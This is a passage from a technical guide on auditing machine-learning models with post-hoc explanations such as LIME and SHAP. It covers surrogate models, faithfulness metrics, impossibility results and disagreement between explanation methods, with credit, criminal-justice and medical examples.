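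LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the asthma pattern, the test data contained the same correlation, so measuring accuracy could not expose the problem.

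### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP also explains single predictions, but instead of fitting a slope, it takes the difference between this person's prediction and a baseline and divides it among the input features. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a set of background records. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing the difference from game theory, where the Shapley formula divides a payout among players who earned it together.

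Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are fixed at this person's values. With p inputs in total, input i receives

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. In other words, the method fixes the inputs one at a time in some order, credits each with the change it causes in the average prediction, and then averages the credits over all possible orders.

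For example, a function might equal 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are again independent and each is 1 half the time, the baseline is 0.25.

| Person's inputs | First input fixed | Second input fixed | Both fixed | Credit to first | Credit to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |

For the person with two 1s, fixing the first input before the second raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, so the first input gets a credit of 0.25. Fixing it after the second raises the average from 0.5 to 1, so it gets a credit of 0.5. The mean of these two credits is 0.375. In each row, the credits add up to the prediction minus 0.25.

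Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive division has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the prediction, absent inputs get nothing, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution. The proof takes v as given, so the user still has to decide how to compute it. Exact calculation is also rarely feasible, because 46 inputs have about 70 trillion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the credits from a sample of subsets. It uses a weighted regression like LIME's, but with weights that yield the Shapley credits.

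Choosing SHAP's background records is the same as choosing the reference point a lender uses to rank its reasons for a refusal. If the background consists of all applicants, SHAP returns exactly the GAM's contributions for the applicant the GAM refused, and utilisation is the main reason. History length becomes the main reason if the background consists of applicants who only just passed.

### What SHAP returns for an additive model

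SHAP reproduces the contributions of any GAM. Fixing an input at a person's value changes a GAM's average score by the height of that input's centred curve at that value, whichever inputs are already fixed. The input therefore gets the same credit in every order, so SHAP's average over orders equals that credit.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this to any model. They split the model's function into single-input effects, pairwise interactions and higher-order interactions, and show that the credit for input i is

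φi = its own effect + ½ of each pairwise interaction it belongs to + ⅓ of each three-way interaction + …

SHAP therefore divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the example, purification gives single effects and an interaction of ±0.25, so the first input's credit is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 for the first person and 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 for the second, as in the table.

The first input has the same value for both people, but it gets three times as much credit in one explanation as in the other. Neither explanation shows that the second input caused the difference. An additive model in which each input contributed 0.375 would produce the same explanation for the first person. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that an input can even get zero credit when it takes part in several interactions, if those interactions cancel out. A lender using SHAP on a black box could therefore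 give two applicants with the same utilisation different reasons for refusal, and neither notice would show why the reasons differed.

An auditor can detect interactions by plotting the credit one input receives against that input's value for many people. For a GAM, the points lie on a single curve. Bordt and von Luxburg confirmed this with a GAM trained on US commuting data, where the Kernel SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. For a model with interactions, the points spread out vertically. In the two-input example, the first input's credit is either 0.375 or 0.125 for people whose first input is 1.

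Bordt and von Luxburg also define n-Shapley values, which show interactions of up to n inputs separately instead of dividing them among the individual inputs. With n = 2, these recover a GA2M exactly. Complex interactions are harder to measure. In simulations, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way interaction would have needed an impractical number of samples.

### When inputs depend on each other

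There are two ways to compute v(S), and they give different results when inputs are dependent. The marginal version fixes the inputs in S at this person's values and fills in the others from randomly chosen background records, even if the combination makes no sense. The conditional version fills in the others only from the records of people who resemble this person on the inputs in S.

Suppose every patient with a certain diagnosis takes a certain drug, nobody else takes it, and half of all patients have the diagnosis. Model A's score is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for everyone else, and it ignores the drug. Model B gives the same scores but adds 10 for anyone with the diagnosis who does not take the drug. No such patient exists in the records, so the two models agree on every one of them. For a patient with both the diagnosis and the drug, the score is 1, the baseline is 0.5,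 and SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 as follows:

| | Marginal: diagnosis | Marginal: drug | Conditional: diagnosis | Conditional: drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Model B | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The marginal credits for model B are far larger than any difference between real patients' scores because the averaging includes the score of 11 for imaginary patients who have the diagnosis but not the drug. A PDP has the same problem, and for model B its curve for the diagnosis rises from 0 to 6. Flexible models can behave erratically where they have no training data, so an explanation of this kind may mostly describe behaviour that never affects anyone.

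The conditional credits avoid imaginary patients, but they give the drug half the credit in model A, which doesn't use it. They do this because knowing that a patient takes the drug reveals the diagnosis. They are also identical for the two models, so an auditor would not learn from them that model B gives a score of 11 to the first patient who stops taking the drug.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but suggest assuming that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which produces the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation is the right definition and that attempts to improve SHAP by making it truly conditional are flawed. Molnar and colleagues are more neutral, describing marginal methods as true to the model but not to the data, and conditional methods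 as showing associations in the data but not the model's mechanism. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance measures based on the two approaches often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated.

The marginal version is better for a refusal notice, because US lenders must name factors they actually considered or scored. A conditional explanation could name race even if the model never received it. This can be useful in a discrimination audit, because credit for an unused input shows that the model's predictions vary with it. Bordt and von Luxburg's results also support using the marginal version for additive models, since it recovers a GAM's curves however dependent the inputs are, while the conditional version is guaranteed to do so only if they are independent.

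Marginal SHAP is often called "interventional", which can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that the term refers to changing the model's inputs without accounting for how they affect one another in the real world. If a patient stops smoking, her blood pressure may fall, but marginal SHAP ignores this effect.

### Fitting a readable model to a black box's scores

All these methods except the simplest conditional ones require running the black box on altered records, which a vendor may not allow. An auditor who has only a list of people with their scores can instead train a readable model, called a surrogate, to predict the scores. Training a surrogate this way is called distillation.

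In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two tree-based GAMs on the same people and inputs. The mimic model predicts the black box's score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Because both models are additive, subtracting one model's curve for an input from the other's shows where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support. They first rescale scores that do not rise in line with risk, and they calculate confidence intervals for the differences.

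They began with scores whose construction they knew. One formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon gave 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these weights from 40 inputs and assigned zero to the rest. For a Chicago police score, the data contained eight inputs the police said they used and eight they said they did not, including race and sex. The mimic model's curves were flat for all eight unused inputs, although those inputs helped predict shootings in the outcome model.

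They then applied the method to COMPAS. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the number of earlier offences but differed elsewhere:

- COMPAS appeared to give defendants aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while the outcome model put the highest risk among the youngest defendants.
- It appeared to rate Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the recorded outcomes supported.
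- It appeared to overstate the risk for women and understate it for men.

These findings are less certain than the ones about Chicago because the mimic model did not match COMPAS scores well. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, it would explain only about half of their variation. A random forest did no better, and adding about 3,000 more people reduced the error only to 1.98, so neither the additive form nor the sample size was the main problem.

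The likely cause is that COMPAS uses inputs missing from the public records. Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and roughly zero for the other three scores they examined.

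The missing inputs matter most for the race curve. If they are correlated with race, the mimic model may use race as a proxy for them, which is Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis. The curve is still evidence that COMPAS scores differ by race among people who are alike on the other recorded inputs, but it can't show that COMPAS uses race. The method's great advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, whereas Sybil's auditors did.

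### Replacing the black box with a nomogram

A surrogate can also replace the black box. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with nomograms that predict death within a year of a heart transplant. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each of a patient's characteristics and converts the total into a risk.

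Their method, PRiSM, uses the black box's log-odds to calculate a PDP-style curve for every input and a heat map for every pair of inputs. With 22 inputs, this gives 22 curves and 231 heat maps. PRiSM then uses these as terms in a regression fitted to patients' actual outcomes, which selects and weights the useful ones. Because the outcomes determine which terms are kept, Pigot and colleagues do not regard PRiSM as distillation. An optional second stage keeps the selected terms but relearns their shapes from the outcomes.

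The data covered 50,356 US transplant recipients. The researchers trained their models on operations from 2000 to 2016, chose settings using those from 2017 to 2019, and tested on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022, of whom 859 died. The table shows the AUC of five original models, their nomograms, and shorter nomograms from the second stage. IMPACT is a published clinical score.

| Original model | AUC | Nomogram AUC (terms) | Short nomogram AUC (terms) |
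|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 (9) | 0.620 (5) |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 (21) | 0.625 (9) |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 (30) | 0.641 (10) |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 (22) | 0.624 (8) |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 (26) | 0.646 (11) |

Pigot and colleagues decided in advance that a nomogram must keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUC exceeded 0.5, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. All five full nomograms passed, but among the short ones only those from logistic regression and XGBoost did. The test was fairly strict in absolute terms, since XGBoost's nomogram could lose only about 0.015 in AUC. But none of the original models predicted deaths well, so the study does not show that PRiSM would preserve the accuracy of a much stronger black box that relied on complex interactions.

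The method also shares the weakness of PDPs, because it averages the black box over combinations of inputs that may be rare. Pigot and colleagues accept that this could distort which terms PRiSM selects, but they consider the nomograms' preserved accuracy to be evidence against a serious problem. The nomograms also recovered known structure. For example, the one for IMPACT had steps at exactly the bilirubin levels where the published score adds points.

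Whether a nomogram like this is a good explanation depends on which model the hospital uses. IMPACT predicted about 56% more deaths than occurred in the test period, while its nomogram predicted about 16% more, so the nomogram is clearly better as a replacement. But it is misleading as an explanation of IMPACT because it gives patients different risks. If doctors continued to act on IMPACT's predictions, a patient's points on the nomogram would not explain the risk that influenced her treatment.

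Once the nomogram replaces the original model, its terms make up the whole calculation, and the auditor can check it like any other GA2M. A harmful pattern such as the asthma effect could well remain after the conversion, but reviewers could then see the term and remove it. Pigot and colleagues mention that implausible terms could be adjusted but did not test this.

They also trained additive models directly on the outcomes. A spline GAM with 22 terms had an AUC of 0.645 and an EBM with 42 terms had 0.647, so converting the black box brought no detectable gain in accuracy. PRiSM also needs outcome data, so a hospital able to use it could usually fit a GAM instead. Conversion makes more sense if the hospital wants to keep what an established model has learned or to have a shorter list of terms than an EBM provides.

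## Testing whether a post-hoc explanation matches the model

An organisation that keeps its black-box model will usually show the auditor SHAP or LIME results for it. An auditor can check a GAM's explanation with simple arithmetic, because the heights of its curves add up to the model's score. Nobody has a correct explanation of a black box to compare the SHAP or LIME results with, so auditors instead use the explanation to predict how the model behaves and check whether those predictions are correct.

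### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer ask how closely someone could reproduce a black box's predictions for new cases by reading the effects off its explanation and adding them up. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the explanation on the training cases only.
2. Turn it into one curve per input. PDP and ALE already produce curves. SHAP and LIME produce a number for each person and input, so the software sorts people into 20 bins by their value of the input, averages the numbers in each bin and joins the averages with straight lines.
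3. Shift each curve so that it averages zero. For a new case, add up the heights of the curves and a constant.
4. Compare the total with the black box's own prediction for that case.

The score is the rebuilt model's R² against the black box's predictions, so a rebuilt model that gave everyone the average prediction would score 0. The procedure fits only the constant, so a learning algorithm cannot produce a good score by filling in what the explanation left out.

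Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 records each, and 9 synthetic designs in which they set the correlations and interactions. The black boxes were random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. As a control, they shuffled the heights within each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong input values. The table shows averages over the real datasets and all four kinds of model.

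| Method | R², intact | R², shuffled | R², each curve rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The shuffled explanations did worse than the average prediction, so the test responds to what an explanation contains. For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by its best-fitting factor, after which the four methods differed much less. LIME shrinks its slopes towards zero, so its curves were mostly too flat rather than wrongly shaped. Anyone given the original LIME results would still see effects that were too small.

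SHAP's lead over PDP depends on correlated inputs. PDP was slightly better on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. SHAP was ahead on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average.

Auditors can also use rescaling as an easy check for distortion. It should not improve a PDP's match if the inputs are independent, so a large improvement suggests that correlations have distorted the curves. In the synthetic design with a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the match by 59% for the neural network but by only 4% for the random forest. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that correlation reduces R² by 1% to 2% for typical tabular data, based on a synthetic design with a correlation of 0.30. On their real datasets, rescaling raised the PDP score from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%, so the reduction in practice may well be larger.

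They also left out one dataset because the PDPs for its support vector machine were so inaccurate that this case dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this case was the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. An auditor should run the test on the specific model being audited, since good averages across other models do not rule out such a failure.

### What a score of 0.8 leaves open

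An R² of 0.798 means the SHAP curves don't reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. If a lender's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the risk rebuilt from the curves typically differs from the black box's prediction by 20 × √0.202, or about 9 points.

Some of that gap comes from how the test works, not from errors in the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer worked with probabilities because some tree-based models output risks of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. Even a GAM that is additive in log-odds would score below 1 when its effects are added as probabilities. The test also adds up single-input curves, so an explanation that conveys an interaction scores no higher for it. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the score with the black box's additive share. If the additive share is 85% and the SHAP curves reproduce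 80% of the variation, 15 points of the shortfall come from the black box's interactions and five from the explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer then compared the rebuilt predictors with the real outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Spline GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
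| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer use the first three rows to argue for keeping the black box and explaining it instead of using a GAM. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants an overview of which inputs matter and in which direction. But the AUC here measures how well an explanation predicts outcomes, not how well it describes the model. A plain linear model did better than the predictors rebuilt from ALE and LIME, so a predictor needs little information to reach a fairly high AUC on these datasets. Only 8 of the 13 datasets have a yes-or-no outcome, and none concerns credit or criminal justice. They excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values.

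Average agreement also does not guarantee that the reason given to one person is right. If the rebuilt score were exact for 98% of applicants and wrong by one standard deviation for the other 2%, R² would still be 0.98. The test also replaces each person's own SHAP values with averages over people who have similar input values. A lender that must give each applicant the real reasons for a refusal therefore gets much less assurance from a high R² than from a GAM, whose contributions are exact for everyone. On these datasets, choosing the GAM would have lowered AUC by 0.017.

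Checking that an individual's SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline does not show whether they match the model. Selbæk and Hammer point out that fabricated values with the same total would pass any test that uses only the total. If a lender swapped an applicant's values for utilisation and history length, the sum would still be correct, but the main reason given for the refusal might be wrong.

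Software can also introduce errors. For numerical predictions, the standard LIME package stores two copies of its coefficients, one with the signs reversed, and Selbæk and Hammer warn that the obvious copy to use is the one with reversed signs. They now check their code on a model whose output they know rises with one input, which an auditor can also do in a few minutes.

### Metrics that reward damaged explanations

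Researchers have proposed many other metrics for explanation quality. To find out which ones work, Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, by adding three levels of noise or by shuffling the curves, and recorded how often each metric scored the intact version higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Metric | What it measures | Correct, all damage | Correct, shuffled curves |
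|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether predictions change more when inputs with larger attributions are replaced by their averages | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | How well the summed curves match the black box | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes after a tiny change to the case | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | The error in predicting how small random changes affect the output | 73.8% | 34.7% |
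| Sparseness | Whether a few inputs get most of the credit | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the credit is spread | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The shuffled explanation usually got a better infidelity score than the real one. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric's dependence on the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Damaged explanations got better sparseness and complexity scores at every level of damage, because noise tends to inflate the credit given to a few inputs, which makes the explanation look more focused. Neither metric was designed to measure faithfulness, but an auditor may find them listed next to metrics that were. Max-sensitivity did well here, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that was identical for everyone.

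The experiment damaged curves, which may favour the authors' curve-based test. Their test still did no better than faithfulness correlation, as they acknowledge.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on synthetic images of simple shapes, took the correct explanation from each tree's structure and applied four metrics, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. None gave the correct explanation a perfect score, and the best was 30% off. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. However, the explanations they treated as correct weighted each pixel by its role in building the tree, which may not match the effect of changing that pixel in a particular image. A metric can also rank explanations correctly even if their absolute scores are wrong, so faithfulness correlation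 may still be useful for comparing two explanations of the same model.

Many metrics for evaluating explanations perturb inputs, as LIME and SHAP do. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) found that two such metrics have objectives so similar to those of LIME and SHAP that they fail on the same models. A good score on these metrics is therefore not independent evidence that a LIME or SHAP explanation matches the model.

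### Why valid metrics can contradict each other

Two faithfulness metrics can give conflicting results without either being defective. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a lender's refusal score is 0.6 if an applicant has a low income, high debt or both, plus 0.3 if her credit history is short. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. One explanation of her score names her low income, and another names her short credit history.

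| Reason named | Score if this were her only problem | Score if she had only the other two problems |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Short history | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A sufficiency metric tests whether the named reason alone would produce most of the score, so it favours low income. A comprehensiveness metric measures how far the score falls when the named reason is removed. Removing low income changes nothing, because high debt alone adds the same 0.6, so this metric favours short history. SHAP would give each of the three reasons a credit of 0.3 if its baseline were an applicant with none of the problems.

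Shanklin and colleagues argue that no metric is right for every purpose because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation implies about the model. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs a comprehensiveness metric, while a supervisor who wants to know whether income alone could get people refused needs a sufficiency metric.

They apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. The procedure groups related inputs into reasons, uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and lists the reasons with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to picking the notice that scores best on one variant of faithfulness correlation. They think the purpose of the notices supports some of the choices built into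 that metric but leaves others open. An auditor should therefore ask the lender why it chose its metric and what score the explanations received.

### What a SHAP value cannot reveal about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is unsafe to infer from an input's positive SHAP value that raising the input would raise the prediction, though people often make this inference.

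A SHAP value doesn't show whether a prediction would rise or fall if the input increased slightly. Suppose a model predicts risk from blood pressure alone, with an average prediction of 20% and a prediction of 30% for a patient whose blood pressure is 140. The SHAP value for that patient's blood pressure is +10 percentage points whether the risk curve is rising or falling at 140, because it measures only how far the prediction is from the average.

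The theorem covers any method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline average, and for an additive model, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's own curve. SHAP has both properties. LIME is outside the theorem. The proof also needs three assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the person's value.
- Some of the baseline data lie outside the range the user is asking about.
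- The model can take any shape within that range and can consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

Under these assumptions, a user who relies on the attribution alone to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as a rising and a falling prediction, cannot be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. For any rule the user adopts, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1.

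The theorem therefore means that someone who knows only a SHAP value for a flexible model cannot be sure of predicting the effect of a small input change better than by guessing. It does not imply that SHAP values are miscalculated, that they mislead for most models, or that they fail for models known to be simple. For a linear model, they show the direction of an effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained models to see whether the problem arises outside the proof. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used each explanation method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing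 in many other cases. More recently, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that neither LIME nor SHAP fully captured the direction of change when an input was altered.

This mistake has appeared in published medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trial eligibility rules in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. A value near zero can also mean that the model is highly sensitive to the input but its prediction for this case happens to be near the average.

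### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation of a single prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases. The pattern must be one that the user couldn't already rule out from the prediction itself and any background knowledge, such as that the model is a decision tree. This is a weak requirement, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

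A SHAP explanation of a decision tree is informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, but not otherwise. The slope of the model's output at a given case is informative only if the user knows that the slope cannot change too quickly from one input to another. A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that gets a different result. It is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer case must then get the original result. Most software only searches for a nearby counterfactual and does not guarantee that it is the nearest. When a model is so complex that one of these explanations is uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too.

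The same limit applies to a GAM if its curves can be trees of any depth. SHAP gives a GAM's contributions exactly, but an auditor can't infer the rest of a curve from one exact point if the curve may jump anywhere. The organisation can solve this by providing the complete curves, which also show how many steps each one has. For a black box, Günther and colleagues recommend providing information about the model's complexity or stability with the explanation.

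These theorems are consistent with the R² of 0.798 for SHAP because they cover every model that fits the explanations, including models that behave wildly between the explained cases. Selbæk and Hammer tested models trained on real data, and these were regular enough for the average SHAP curves to carry over to new cases. An auditor cannot assume that an unfamiliar model is this regular, but can measure its regularity by running the same test on held-out records.

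*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked by the software Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and job grade are nearly interchangeable, and two equally good models rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that always puts one above the other (complete) and always matches the model in use (faithful) has to flip when the lender replaces the first model with the second, so it isn't stable. Choosing a GAM does not avoid this problem, because correlated inputs also leave its curves undetermined.

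### How often explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can rank features differently even when both describe the model correctly. Suppose a risk score rises by 2 for each missed payment and by 1 for each recent loan application, and an applicant has an average number of missed payments but three more applications than average. SHAP gives missed payments 0 and applications 3. LIME, if it recovers the slopes exactly, gives them 2 and 1, which reverses the ranking. Multiplying LIME's slopes by the applicant's differences from the average gives 0 and 3 again.

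*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) first documented how common conflicts between explanation methods were in practice. Of 25 data scientists interviewed at US technology and finance companies, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal, in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

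Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs. When data scientists were shown conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

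Newer comparisons of SHAP and LIME range from close agreement to almost none:

- In credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared 8 of their top 10 inputs but ordered them differently. LIME's top input was only eleventh for SHAP.
- For heart failure, *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports the same top three inputs from both.
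- For stages of hepatitis C, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports between one and four shared inputs among the top five, depending on the model and the stage.
- For diabetes, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* also included a method that shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.
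- For epileptic seizures, *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* reports an average overlap of 0.24, the number of shared inputs divided by the number that either method named. With lists of equal length, that is about four shared inputs in ten. The paper nevertheless describes this as consistency.

An auditor who has run only one explanation method cannot assume that a second would agree with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both were meant to compute the same quantity. Its protocol first checks that the methods explain the same output using the same inputs, then compares how each handles the inputs it leaves out.

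Running each method twice on the same case also helps. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs as SHAP's. A difference between SHAP and a single LIME run may be no larger than the difference between two LIME runs.

Explanations can also differ because the underlying models differ. In 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that attributions differed systematically between tree-based and linear models even when their predictions were identical. This supports Rudin's warning that a substitute with the same outputs as a model can misdescribe it.

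### How defenders of post-hoc methods respond

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend checking a black box by deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. For example, an auditor might ask whether changing one input by up to 5% ever moves the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five runs of the model, and no false alarms. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, which is still manageable for most tabular models. The guarantee does not hold for tree-based models, whose output can jump at a cut-off, so an auditor would have to test more values.

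Direct testing works well when an auditor already suspects a specific problem. An auditor who suspects that a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective can switch asthma on and off in every patient's record and compare the predictions. The differences are the exact effects of that change on the model's predictions for those patients, including any effects from interactions between asthma and other features. As in the Sybil audit, though, the auditor has to know what to look for.

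Another response is to use several methods and trust what they agree on. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations visually and treats agreement across methods as the most informative signal. On German credit data, it found coherent patterns for loan duration, loan amount and the applicant's bank account status. Agreement is some evidence, but methods that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. For example, unrealistic combinations of inputs can distort both PDP and the usual form of SHAP. Averaging two conflicting rankings does not settle the conflict either, because, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* points out, it produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

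*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains neural networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could be useful if it makes the network simpler, but agreement produced by training does not by itself show that the explanations are right. The paper treats explanations in general as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

That is probably the most defensible use of post-hoc methods in an audit. Günther and colleagues also accept them as a heuristic for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. For example, LIME gave weight to the word "Posting" in messages about religion, which pointed to a fault. Counting the word in the training data confirmed the fault, and that count would have been convincing even if LIME's exact weights were wrong.

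A post-hoc explanation that shows nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model has no problem, because a SHAP value can be near zero for an input that the model uses. Günther and colleagues note that a model's owner can also deliberately make these explanations look harmless. An auditor who must rely on them should compute them independently and confirm anything important by running the model directly.

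## Whether people find errors with these explanations

Software can measure how closely an explanation matches a model, but an auditor can still miss a fault that a perfectly faithful explanation shows. Researchers study this by giving people a model, with or without an explanation, and asking them to predict what the model will do, notice when it is wrong, or make decisions with its help. People who do well on one of these tasks often do no better on the others.

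### Predicting what a model will do

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either its coefficients and predictions or only its predictions. These groups saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. The fifth group had no model.

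Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-input model guessed best, while those who could see the coefficients of the eight-input model guessed worst. The predictions of a GAM with dozens of curves are likely to be even harder to guess.

These participants only had to add up dollars. A GAM for a yes-or-no outcome adds log-odds, which are harder to reason about. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks are 10% and 25%. Each raises the same input by one unit, which adds 1.61 to the log-odds. To find her new risk, Alice has to convert 10% to odds, multiply them by 5 and convert the result back to a probability, 35.7%. Bob's risk rises to 62.5%, above the model's 50% threshold for high risk.

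Their remedy is the linearised additive model, which keeps the trained curves but replaces the S-shaped conversion to probability with a straight line:

risk = 0.5 + total score / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

For everyone whose risk stays between the cut-offs, dividing a curve's height by 5.2 gives its contribution to the probability, so a height of 1.61 adds 31 percentage points.

| | Logistic model, before and after | Rise | Linearised model, before and after | Rise |
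|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10.0% to 35.7% | 25.7 points | 7.7% to 38.7% | 31.0 points |
| Bob | 25.0% to 62.5% | 37.5 points | 28.9% to 59.8% | 31.0 points |

Dervovic and colleagues tested both versions on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Participants saw the coefficients of small two-input models and predicted how a change in one input would affect the output. They predicted the direction of the change correctly 3 to 16 percentage points more often with the linearised version than with the logistic one, and its size 23 to 50 points more often. With the logistic version, the most common answer about size was "don't know". Participants were not told which type of model they were using, so even those who knew the odds formula had no particular reason to apply it. The models also had straight-line effects, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to curved effects.

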